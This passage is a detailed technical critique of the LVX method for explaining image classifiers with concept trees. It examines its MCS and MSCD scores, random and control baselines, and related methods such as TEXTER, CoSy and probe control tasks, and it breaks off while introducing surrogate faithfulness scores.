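MCS compares a tree with annotations, so it measures plausibility, although Yang and Wang take the higher MCS as a sign that the trees match the classifier's internal representation better. A faithful tree for the classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them would include less about ears and muzzles, and could easily score worse.

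The annotations are not independent of LVX either. ChatGPT wrote the first version of each annotated tree, and it also writes LVX's drafts. Several versions of CLIP then proposed the five most likely attributes for each image, and people checked and revised the result. CLIP also filters LVX's support images. For the chest X-rays, Yang and Wang left out the human check, so MedCLIP chose both the support images and the attributes that counted as correct.

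#### Random explanations do nearly as well

Yang and Wang's tables include a useful baseline. It takes the tree for the predicted class, picks five nodes at random and joins them into an explanation. These are some of the MCS results on ImageNet:

| Network | Random nodes | LVX |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.52 | 23.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.59 | 25.99 |
| ViT-T16 (smallest transformer) | 15.07 | 15.91 |
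| ViT-L16 (largest transformer) | 27.27 | 29.29 |

LVX beats the random explanations for all eight ImageNet networks, but only by 6–7%. Another of Yang and Wang's scores counts the edits needed to turn an explanation into the annotated tree. For ResNet-50, a random explanation needs 9.68 edits on average and an LVX explanation needs 9.09. With 50,000 annotated images, even differences this small may well be statistically reliable.

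The baseline also casts doubt on Yang and Wang's suggestion that larger networks allow better explanations. From the smallest transformer to the largest, LVX's score rises by 13.38 points, but the random score rises by 12.20. A random explanation uses only the network's predicted class, so most of the rise probably comes from better classification, since an explanation for the wrong class will rarely match the annotation.

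On CIFAR-10, the random explanations even scored higher than the unrefined drafts. For ResNet-50, they scored 28.96, while choosing the nearest nodes in the draft scored 28.09. Nearly a third of the improvement from refinement therefore only brings LVX up to chance.

The rest of the improvement may not come from the network. LVX's prompt for growing a tree asks specifically for "visual attributes", while the draft includes properties that no photograph shows. Adding visual attributes to any node might bring the tree closer to annotations of photographs. A simple control would be to prune and grow the same number of nodes at random, using the same prompts. If that also raised MCS by nearly three points, the visit counts would account for little of the gain.

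#### A different criterion gives a different tree

Yang and Wang's alternative to visit counts, a fixed threshold for activation size, gave these results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Refinement criterion | MCS | MSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 31.1 | −1.3 |
| Activation size, threshold 0.01 | 23.4 | −0.3 |
| Activation size, threshold 0.1 | 26.9 | −0.8 |
| Activation size, threshold 0.3 | 25.3 | −0.5 |

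None of the activation versions agreed with the annotations as well as the unrefined draft did. Yang and Wang reasonably prefer visit counts, but "what the network recognises" has no single meaning, since two sensible measures of it lead to trees of different depth and content. MSCD can't show which measure is right, because it uses the same distances as the visit counts and so favours them.

### Stability and the user study

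Yang and Wang tested stability by adding noise to images, or blanking out part of them, and comparing the explanations before and after. Their main competitor was TrDec, a decoder trained to produce a tree of attributes from the network's embedding. With ResNet-18, an MCS of 100 means that the explanation did not change:

| Change to the image | TrDec | LVX |
|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 65.3 | 69.7 |
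| Stronger noise | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Part of the image blanked out | 65.4 | 68.1 |

LVX is somewhat more stable, which makes its explanations easier to rely on. But an explanation that always listed the whole class tree would score 100 as long as the predicted class stayed the same. An explanation should also change if the noise changes what the network computes, and these scores do not distinguish that kind of change from one caused by an unreliable method.

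The user study has a similar limitation. Yang and Wang showed 37 people 15 images each, with four explanations per image. Participants chose the LVX explanation 57.66% of the time (320 of 555 choices), TrDec 22.88%, a version of LVX that names only the nearest node 15.68%, and the most common explanation in the test set 3.78%. They clearly preferred LVX, but they were choosing the explanation that best matched the image. They knew nothing about the network's computation, so they could judge whether the image showed a bushy tail, but not whether the network had used it. Yang and Wang rightly present the study as a test of plausibility.

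### What MSCD measures

That leaves MSCD as the only one of these scores that Yang and Wang present as a measure of faithfulness. For a set of test images and a tree, it is

MSCD = average of *D*(*g*(*x*), *Pᵥ*) over all test images *x* and all nodes *v*

where *D* is the distance LVX uses to count visits. Yang and Wang reason that if a tree matches the network's internal representation, the embeddings of test images will lie close to its nodes.

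They also write that refinement "explicitly minimizes MSCD", and give this as the reason for LVX's good results. That is an overstatement, since no step of refinement calculates MSCD. Refinement removes the node that is least often the nearest, but this node may still be fairly close to every image. Suppose half the dog photographs have squared distances of 1 to the tail, 9 to the nose and 2 to the collar, and the other half have 9, 1 and 2. The collar is never the nearest node, so refinement removes it, although it is the closest on average. MSCD then gets slightly worse, rising from −0.401 to −0.399.

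Such cases are probably unusual. Refinement generally removes distant nodes and adds detail where many images already land, so it should usually lower MSCD. The improvement in the ablation is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. It does show that changes made using the training images also help on new images of the same classes, which rules out one kind of overfitting. But the ablation uses nearly the same criterion as refinement, and a tree that describes the network should also do well under a different one.

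The dog tree shows how MSCD can improve without the tree becoming more faithful. Take a single photograph with squared distances of 1 to the tail, 4 to the nose and 9 to the collar:

| Change | Squared distances | MSCD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 4, 9 | −0.341 |
| Remove the collar | 1, 4 | −0.458 |
| Remove the collar and the nose | 1 | −0.693 |
| Add a closer picture to the nose node | 1, 2, 9 | −0.401 |
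| Halve all embeddings and double the head's weights | 0.25, 1, 2.25 | −0.890 |

Removing the collar improves the MSCD score whether or not the network recognises collars, because any node farther away than average makes the average worse. The tree with the best score has only one node, since MSCD doesn't penalise leaving out something the network represents.

Adding a picture to a node can never make the score worse, since only the nearest picture counts. The new picture of a nose may be closer because it shows a dog of the same breed on the same grass. A method that collects more pictures per node will therefore tend to get a better MSCD.

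The last row changes nothing that matters. As with the stretched ears axis of the husky classifier, the changes to the embeddings and the weights cancel out:

(2*wₖ*) · (*z*/2) + *bₖ* = *wₖ* · *z* + *bₖ*

All class scores and predictions stay the same. The order of the distances is also unchanged, so the visit counts, refined trees and explanations are identical. Yet MSCD improves from −0.341 to −0.890, a larger change than refinement produced in any of Yang and Wang's four comparisons.

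MSCD should therefore never be used to compare networks. On CIFAR-10, ViT-S has an MSCD of −1.677 and ResNet-18 has −0.971, but the difference may simply be because ViT-S's embeddings lie closer together. Comparing two trees for the same network avoids this problem, though not the others.

Comparisons between explanation methods also need care. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, TrDec has an MSCD of −0.236, the most common explanation has −0.430 and LVX has −1.329. It is not entirely clear whether the average covers a class's whole tree or only the nodes in each image's explanation. If it covers only the explanation, LVX has another advantage, because it explains each image by choosing the nodes with the smallest total distance. The other two methods do not choose nodes by distance, so one would then expect LVX to have a lower MSCD even if all three were equally faithful.

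### The same trees for different heads

Like the visit counts, MSCD fails to capture how the head uses the embedding. LVX uses the head only to choose which class's tree to look up for a new image. Two networks with the same feature extractor *g* but different heads therefore get the same class trees, apart from chance variation in the language model's replies.

Refinement can remove the attribute that decides a prediction. Suppose one network's head adds 3 to the score for "dog" when the embedding indicates a collar, and another network's head adds nothing. A wolf-like husky wearing a collar scores 1.5 in the first network, which labels it a dog, and −1.5 in the second, which doesn't. In both networks, only 5 of the 100 training images are assigned to the collar node, so refinement removes it from both trees. This does no harm for the second network, but LVX can no longer explain why the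 first labels the husky a dog.

One could defend LVX by saying that its trees describe what the feature extractor recognises, not how the network decides. This claim is more modest, and the evidence supports it better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this kind of gap, between what a method measures and what its users claim, as one of four ways explanations of neural networks go wrong. Its title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for running many statistical tests at once.

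Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, argue that methods that match words to a network's whole embedding, as LVX does, describe what is visible in an image, which may not be what drives the prediction. In their example, an earlier method of this kind explains the prediction "cat" with "cushions". Their own method, TEXTER, first finds the few features that contributed most to the score for "cat". It then generates an image that strongly activates those features and finds words that match that image, in this case "whisker spots".

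Yamauchi and colleagues checked whether the generated images preserve what led to the original predictions. On 1,000 ImageNet test images, ResNet-50 gave the generated image the original label 92% of the time. A vision transformer did so only 11% of the time, but 99% when the features came from a sparse autoencoder. High rates are partly expected because TEXTER designs each image to activate features that raise the score for that class, though the 11% result shows that this design doesn't guarantee the original label.

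LVX could include the head in a simpler way, by multiplying each number in an embedding by its weight for the class before measuring distances. In the husky classifier with an embedding of ears and snow, a husky in snow is at (1, 3), the support image for ears is at (1, 0) and the one for snow is at (0, 3). The original head has weights of 0.1 for ears and 1 for snow, which gives the husky a squared distance of 9 to ears and 0.01 to snow. The retrained head has weights of 3 and 0, which gives 0 to ears and 9 to snow. The husky is now closest to the support image for the feature each network uses. Halving the embeddings and doubling the weights would no longer change any distance. The refined tree would still need testing on some other criterion.

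### A lesson from probes

Researchers who study probes have dealt with a similar problem, because a probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check. They trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech a word was, using the embedding that the language model ELMo gave the word in its sentence.

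For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. If "dog" gets the label for adverbs, it is an adverb in every sentence. There is no rule to discover, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity:

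| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate, but the control shows that the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

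A similar control for LVX would shuffle the names of a tree's nodes but leave the pictures in place, so the node with pictures of tails might be named "collar". MSCD depends only on the pictures, so the dog tree would still score −0.341. If the shuffled tree were then refined, pruning would work as before, but the language model would add details about collars to the node with pictures of tails. If MSCD still improved about as much as with the correct names, the improvement would be little evidence that the network recognises the named attributes.

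Control tasks, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents as a baseline for probes, have a weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a different kind of probe reached 74.48% on a random labelling of words, less than 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. An embedding that makes its word easy to identify also makes a random labelling easier to learn.

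A control also has to target a shortcut that the method could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that use a language model's internal state at one point in its written reasoning to predict whether a patch with that state will succeed, meaning that the model recovers when the state is inserted into it. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by relying on position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that a probe relying on position alone would do no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes did better on the real labels.

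For LVX, an obvious shortcut is the number of pictures on a node, because a node with 30 pictures has more chances to be the nearest than one with 5. A suitable control would replace each node's pictures with the same number drawn at random from the whole class. If "floppy ears" gets 40 visits with its own pictures and 38 with random pictures of dogs, the visits are not evidence that the network recognises floppy ears.

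### Many explanations can fit equally well

Even if a tree passes such controls, other explanations may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking whether the first is 1 without the second or the second is 1 without the first. These methods always give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

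Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way of reading its neurons as logical steps. There were about 536 per circuit on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and searching for them in the network. They counted a match only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms matched the network, in 159 different ways altogether.

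When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. The researchers could not list all the explanations for larger networks, but in one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. It is still unclear whether networks of practical size are equally ambiguous.

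Concept trees are ambiguous in an even simpler way, because MSCD ignores the links between nodes. The nodes "tail", "nose" and "collar" can be arranged below "dog" in 16 different trees with the same MSCD, including one where the nose belongs to the collar and the collar to the tail. With *n* attributes, a class has (*n* + 1)^(*n* − 1) possible trees. The CIFAR-10 classes have about 29 attributes each, so each has roughly 10⁴¹ possible trees with the same score. The links affect refinement, since removing a node also removes everything below it, but no step tests whether the network represents a bushy tail as a kind of tail.

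How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network has a single ideal explanation, consisting of its own learned representations and computations, and that other explanations are faithful to the extent that they match it. On that view, most of the 45,543 explanations must be wrong in some respect. Méloux and colleagues also consider a more practical view, that several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

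Even on the practical view, a tree needs testing. The rules "it has pointed ears" and "there is snow" both fit nearly all the training photographs of huskies, but they give opposite predictions for a husky on grass. Someone who relies on the wrong rule will eventually mispredict the network's output.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests reducing this ambiguity by allowing fewer kinds of explanation or by using more demanding tests, which usually involve intervening on the network. LVX takes the first approach, since it considers only attributes and arrangements that the language model proposes. This produces a single tree for each class, but much of the tree's form comes from the language model. *Dead Salmons* advises readers to treat such a restriction as an assumption, not a finding.

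### Tests that could tell the difference

No later study appears to have directly tested whether LVX's trees describe the networks they come from. Such tests would not be difficult, because LVX leaves the classifier unchanged and can reuse its support images.

One could test the trees against the network's predictions, which play no part in refinement. Schwalbe and colleagues do something similar for class hierarchies when they descend a tree to a class and compare the result with ordinary classification. For LVX, one could search the trees of all classes for the nodes nearest to an image and check whether they belong to the class the network predicts. In Yang and Wang's example of a white shark labelled a killer whale, the nearest nodes should come from the killer whale's tree. This test needs a control that uses ordinary pictures of killer whales, because pictures of tail flukes also show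 killer whales and might predict the class even if the network doesn't recognise flukes. If the ordinary pictures predict the network's answers just as well, the attributes add nothing.

Swapping trees between networks would show whether refinement captures anything specific to one network. Suppose the tree refined for network A reproduces 80 of A's predictions on 100 images. If the tree refined for network B reproduces 79 of them, refinement has mostly produced a better tree for the class in general. If B's tree reproduces only 60, A's tree contains something particular to A. Refining a second tree for A would show how much two trees can differ by chance. MSCD would suit this comparison less well, because a tree adjusted to A's distances should have some advantage on A even if it only fits the network without describing it.

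A further control would refine trees for untrained networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two such tests for methods that highlight important pixels. They compare the results for a trained network with those for an untrained network of the same design, or for one trained on randomly shuffled labels. The paper points out that a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, can also highlight parts of an image that look relevant. Heap and colleagues' results for sparse autoencoders suggest that LVX might likewise produce sensible trees for networks with random weights, since similar pictures can have similar embeddings even before training.

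Twenty random copies of a network are enough for a basic statistical test. If the trained network's tree scores better than all 20, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The score would have to be independent of scale, because random weights can make embeddings much larger or smaller. One way to do this would be to divide each squared distance by the typical squared distance between images of the same class.

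The most informative test would plant an attribute whose role is known in advance. Researchers could add a small blue square to some of the training photographs of dogs and add a node for it to the tree, since a language model would never suggest one. They could then vary how common the square is and whether the head uses it, while keeping the feature extractor the same. If the tree is supposed to explain the network's decisions, the visit counts would probably give the wrong result in two of the four cases:

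| Blue square in training photographs of dogs | Does the head use it? | Should the tree include it? | Probable result of visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | Yes | Included |
| Common | No | No | Included |
| Rare | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| Rare | No | No | Removed |

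## Do the words on a node name what the network responds to?

In LVX, only the support images link the words "long tail" to the classifier, so the node stands for whatever those images have in common in the embedding space. That may be a long tail, dogs in general, lawns or a style of photography.

Yang and Wang acknowledge three faults in their support images: some show the wrong thing or too much, some are unlike the classifier's training data, and the image sources may be biased. Any of these faults can give a node a name that doesn't match what the network responds to.

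### From a word to a set of pictures

An ambiguous word such as "crane" does fairly little harm when LVX uses the nearest support image, because a photograph of a bird is usually closest to an image of another bird. It does more harm in the version that averages the support images, which needs less computation. If the bird images lie at 0 on some axis and an equal number of machine images lie at 10, their average is 5. A bird photograph at 1 is then 1 unit from the nearest image but 4 units from the average.

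People can sort out ambiguous words by hand only when they notice them, and the ImageNet trees have 26,928 attributes. Adding the class name helps, since "an elephant's trunk" can hardly mean a tree trunk or a car trunk. But it also makes the search more likely to return whole elephants, which makes it harder to tell whether the classifier responds to the trunk.

Cropping each picture to the relevant part would remove unrelated content, but it can make another problem worse. The classifier learned from photographs of whole animals, so it may represent a close-up of tail fur in a way unrelated to tails.

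Yang and Wang handle unusual or biased pictures by keeping them out of the classifier's training. This protects the classifier but not the explanation, which still depends on where the classifier places those pictures. Their chest X-ray experiment is safer in this respect because its support images came from the network's training data.

The CLIP filter removes many plainly wrong pictures, but it makes the explanation depend on a second network. CLIP measures whether a picture matches a phrase. A long-tailed dog on a lawn matches "a dog with a long tail" very well, so the filter would keep that picture, lawn included. If CLIP has learned a misleading association with a phrase, the filter can pass that association on to the tree, where it will look like a property of the classifier.

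The filter's strictness is also unclear. Yang and Wang describe the cut-off of 0.5 as a raw cosine similarity, but Yamauchi and colleagues found an average similarity of only about 0.32 between ImageNet photographs and descriptions chosen to match them. A raw cut-off of 0.5 would reject nearly everything, so Yang and Wang may have used a rescaled score.

### A long tail or a lawn

Suppose a classifier's embedding has two numbers, one for the tail (0 for short, 1 for long) and one for grass (from 0 to 3). The search for "long tail" returned dogs on lawns, at (1, 3). The search for "wet nose" returned close-ups of short-tailed dogs taken indoors, at (0, 0). Two new photographs go through the classifier:

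| Photograph | Embedding (tail, grass) | Squared distance to "long tail" | Squared distance to "wet nose" | Nearest node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-tailed dog on grass | (0, 3) | 1 | 9 | Long tail |
| Long-tailed dog indoors | (1, 0) | 9 | 1 | Wet nose |

LVX assigns the short-tailed dog to "long tail" and the long-tailed dog to "wet nose". If most of the dogs in the training images stand on grass, the "long tail" node will also get the most visits, and the language model will add details about tails to a node that mostly represents grass.

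The support images can't reveal the error, because all the long tails in them come with grass. To separate the two, one needs comparison images with every combination of tail and background. For the short-tailed dog on grass, the squared distances are:

| Comparison images | On grass | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed dogs | 1 | 10 |
| Short-tailed dogs | 0 | 9 |

Changing the tail changes the squared distance by 1, while changing the background changes it by 9. The classifier represents tails, but closeness to this node depends mostly on the grass in the background.

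Random pictures of dogs would be a weaker control. If most of them were taken indoors, the "long tail" pictures would be closer to dogs on grass than the random ones, and the node would seem to pass the test. The comparison images have to match the support images in everything except the tail. One way to make them is to edit the tail out of each support image and make an edit of similar size elsewhere in a second copy, in case the classifier responds to traces of editing.

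Even when a layer is trained to output named concepts, its labels may not name what the outputs respond to. For example, an output labelled "long tail" may actually respond to grass in the image.

### Testing a label with generated pictures

Several methods label single neurons, such as one number in the embedding, instead of nodes. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests such labels. An image generator makes pictures of what the label describes, the network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs, and a score compares the neuron's activations on the two sets.

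CoSy uses two scores. The first, AUC, compares every control image with every generated image and is the share of these pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more strongly. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second is the difference between the average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations. If the control images give 1, 2 and 3 and the generated ones give 2.5 and 4, the generated image is higher in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. The averages are 2 and 3.25 and the standard deviation is 1, so the second score is 1.25.

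Kopf and colleagues first checked the test on neurons whose correct labels are known because they produce a network's class scores. For ResNet-18, the correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98, and randomly chosen names had 0.47. They also compared how four networks responded to generated and real pictures of the same 50 classes. The generated pictures caused slightly higher activations, but the ranges overlapped heavily. This is mildly reassuring for LVX, which also uses generated pictures, although the networks had been trained to recognise these classes, not attributes like "long tail".

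They then scored three labelling methods on 50 neurons from a late layer of each network. MILAN writes free descriptions of what activates a neuron, CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose from a long list of words, and INVERT chooses from the dataset's own labels. The average AUCs for networks trained on ImageNet were:

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
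| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Published labels can therefore be little better than chance. Every method also scored lower in earlier layers. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses its labels by AUC. *LINE* (2026), a later labelling method, generates pictures of concepts much as CoSy does, so a good CoSy score would be weaker evidence for LINE than for a method that doesn't generate them this way.

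MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN's labels include "white areas", which image generators have difficulty drawing. Kopf and colleagues reply that an explanation should be understandable anyway, but "white areas" is understandable, and it would be quite a good label for a neuron that responds to snow.

CoSy could also miss the problem with the lawn. Suppose a neuron labelled "long tail" responds only to grass, so that any picture with grass activates it more than any picture without. If 80% of the generated pictures of long-tailed dogs contain grass, compared with 10% of the control photographs, the AUC is 0.85:

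0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

The first term covers pairs where only the generated picture has grass. The second covers pairs where both or neither do, and in these the generated picture scores higher half the time. So the wrong label would score better than many of MILAN's labels. With a control set of short-tailed dogs, 80% of them on grass, the AUC would fall to 0.5. CoSy's random labels are easy to reject, so a harder check of the test would use wrong labels for things that usually appear in the same pictures as the correct concept.

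A node in LVX could be tested the same way, by measuring how close the test images are to the node's support images instead of how strongly they activate a neuron. The test images should come from a different source than the support images. Otherwise, they might be close to the node just because the same generator produced both.

### When random words do as well

Adding descriptive words can improve a network's performance even when the network doesn't use what the words mean. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports an example in CLIP, which can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a waffle". An earlier method had GPT-3, a language model, add descriptions such as "which has a round shape" and averaged the similarities over all the descriptions of a class. This improved accuracy and also seemed to provide an explanation.

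Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and characters, such as "foot loud" and "jmhj, !J#m". They tested this and several other changes on eight datasets:

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3's descriptions | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's descriptions with the words shuffled | 57.55% |
| GPT-3's descriptions of a different class | 55.03% |
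| A general category, such as "food" | 58.96% |

The figures are for one version of CLIP. On two others, GPT-3's descriptions did slightly better than random text, by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging many slightly different phrases, which gives a steadier estimate of what a class looks like. When they used the best-matching description instead of the average, accuracy was no better than with the class name alone.

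The meaning of the added text has some effect, since descriptions of the wrong class reduced accuracy, but the size of the effect varied a lot. Accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63% on satellite images and stayed almost the same on bird species (52.47% and 52.52%). Some of GPT-3's original descriptions were also wrong, such as "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which in this dataset is a dish. Adding the category "food" helps with such ambiguity, which may be why a single general word helped more than a list of details.

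Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) reply in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* that well-chosen descriptions do help. They use the class name only once and leave it out of the descriptions, so the descriptions can't work merely as variations on the name. For each photograph, they take the classes CLIP ranks as most likely and look for descriptions that separate them. "Sailing through the air" might distinguish an albatross from a penguin, while "is a seabird" would not. With at most five selected descriptions per class, accuracy on bird species was 53.80%, compared with 51.79% using the descriptions the language model assigned to each class. On ImageNet, it was 62.57%, compared with 61.99%.

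These gains are modest, and the selection uses a few labelled photographs of each class. It picks the descriptions that CLIP matches more strongly to one class than to competing classes, regardless of why they match. For example, a description could be useful because CLIP associates it with the sea behind the albatross. Applying the same selection to random phrases would show how much of the gain depends on the descriptions making sense.

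These results don't transfer directly to LVX, because its classifier receives no text. LVX's closest equivalent to random words is the control that fills each node with random pictures of the class.

### Words chosen by their bearing on the decision

Two recent methods try to choose words according to what affects the classifier's answer.

#### Language-anchored decomposition

In July 2026, Akash and colleagues introduced language-anchored decomposition, which approximates a classifier's activations by *S* *W*ᵀ, with *S* fixed by CLIP's maps of the named concepts. They argue that this anchor affects which patterns the method finds, not just their names. Without it, the insertion score fell only slightly, to 0.942, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507 (higher is better for both). This is good evidence that CLIP's maps help to find patterns that matter to the classifier.

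It is weaker evidence that the names are right, because the scores come from inserting and removing patterns, whatever their names. Suppose CLIP finds "whiskers" and "pink nose" in exactly the same places, which is quite possible when the grid has only 7 by 7 locations. The two columns of *S* are then the same column *s*, and their contribution to the reconstruction is

*s* *w*₁ᵀ + *s* *w*₂ᵀ = *s* (*w*₁ + *w*₂)ᵀ

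Only the sum of the patterns for "whiskers" and "pink nose" affects the fit. The method could swap the two patterns, or assign the whole sum to "whiskers" and nothing to "pink nose", and reconstruct the activations equally well. Akash and colleagues remove concepts with nearly the same meaning, but these two have different meanings and only appear together.

The ablation also leaves out a control that Roth and colleagues' result suggests, which is to use CLIP's maps for random words. It only compares CLIP's maps for sensible words with no maps at all. If random words also gave a deletion score near 0.9, the benefit would come from having maps of some kind and would not depend on which words were used.

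The medical results show that the deletion score can at least reveal when concepts are in the wrong place. On photographs of the retina, the method scored 0.954, ahead of FACE at 0.863, and the concept "drusen-like structures" marked the yellow deposits typical of one eye disease. On photographs of skin lesions, it scored only 0.418, still better than the other methods. Concepts such as "irregular shape" mostly formed a ring around the lesion, while the classifier seems to have relied on the texture inside it. Akash and colleagues report this as a limitation.

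The method did worse on a vision transformer, where the deletion score was 0.02. That score is hard to interpret because the transformer's head uses a separate summary vector that the deletion leaves intact. But the maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. "Cold blooded" had passed the filters meant to keep only visual concepts, even though the trait is not visible in a photograph.

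#### TEXTER

In TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues measure each feature's contribution to the class score with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the feature's effect as all features rise from zero to their actual values. With a linear head, the effect is constant along the way, so the result is simply

contribution of feature *j* = *wⱼ* × *zⱼ*

For a husky in snow at (1, 3), the classifier that relies on snow gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for ears and 1 × 3 = 3 for snow. The version with the retrained head gives 3 for ears and 0 for snow. Unlike LVX's visit counts, TEXTER can therefore distinguish the two classifiers.

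TEXTER generates its "concept image" from the six features with the largest contributions. A linear function, trained on a fifth of the ImageNet training images, maps the classifier's embedding of this image into CLIP's embedding space. The explanation is the three closest phrases from a list of 130. A language model wrote 100 of these phrases from the class name, and a vision-language model wrote the other 30 from the photograph.

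This design also lets TEXTER explain classes the network did not predict. When a classifier mislabeled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER returned "slender antennae" for the stick insect and "slithering through vegetation" for the snake. Yamauchi and colleagues infer that the network responded to background twigs as if they were an insect's limbs. This is plausible, and removing the twigs from the image could test it.

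TEXTER can still choose the wrong words at the last step. It always returns the closest phrases on its list, so a concept missing from the list gets the name of a similar one. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a type of bird, it gave "pair bonding behavior" for one network, but the features may respond to something much simpler than courtship, such as two birds side by side. The linear map can also introduce errors, because it was trained on real photographs but has to translate artificial images. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, whose method measures influence on the prediction directly, argues that concept images may also contain elements that played no part in the decision.

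Yamauchi and colleagues mainly test the words by measuring their CLIP similarity to TEXTER's own concept images. For ResNet-50, the average similarity was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for Text-To-Concept (the earlier method that produced "cushions" for a cat) and 0.205 for random phrases from the list. In a comparison with original photographs, on a different dataset, Text-To-Concept scored highest at 0.317, followed by TEXTER at 0.311 and random phrases at 0.308. Each method did best on the kind of image it uses to choose its words, so neither comparison shows which method's words are more faithful.

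A third test is more independent. CLIPSeg, a network that marks where a phrase applies in an image, finds the region for each explanation. The test then adds that region to a blank image, or removes it from the photograph, and measures the score of the class. Here a higher insertion score is better, but a lower deletion score is better:

| Network | Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
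| ResNet-50 | Random phrases | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Random phrases | 0.508 | 0.338 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Text-To-Concept | 0.498 | 0.338 |
| DINO ResNet-50 | TEXTER | 0.549 | 0.288 |

TEXTER did best on all five networks Yamauchi and colleagues tested, though sometimes only slightly. Text-To-Concept was often no better than random phrases. But the test only checks whether a phrase points to an important region, and many phrases can point to the same one. In their example, "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover nearly the same pixels. They acknowledge that there is no widely accepted test of faithfulness for explanations in words.

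Neither they nor Akash and colleagues tested their method on a classifier whose cue was known in advance, such as the one that tells wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the picture. For that classifier, a method that names what the network responds to should return "snow" for the wolves.

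## What do the scores for faithfulness measure, and do they agree?

Unlike MSCD, Yang and Wang's score for their trees, most faithfulness scores use the network's output. These scores fall into two families. Surrogate scores compare the network's output with one computed from the explanation alone. Deletion and insertion scores remove or restore concepts in order of importance and measure how quickly the network's performance falls or recovers. Two scores can rank explanations differently, even if they belong to the same family.

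### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja write surrogate scores in a general form:

error = average of *d*(*f*(*x*), *s*(*E*(*x*))) over all inputs *x*

Here *E*(*x*) is the explanation for input *x*, *s* is the surrogate that turns the explanation into an output, and *d* measures how far that output is from the network's output *f*(*x*). The score depends on *s* and *d* as well as on the explanation, so a good score can come from a good explanation or from a powerful surrogate.

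In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) use a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, as the surrogate. They cluster the training images' activations at each of several network layers. The explanation of an image is its path through these clusters, such as 2 → 1 → 2 → 4. The forest learns to predict the network's answer from this path, and the score is the share of images on which the forest and the network agree.

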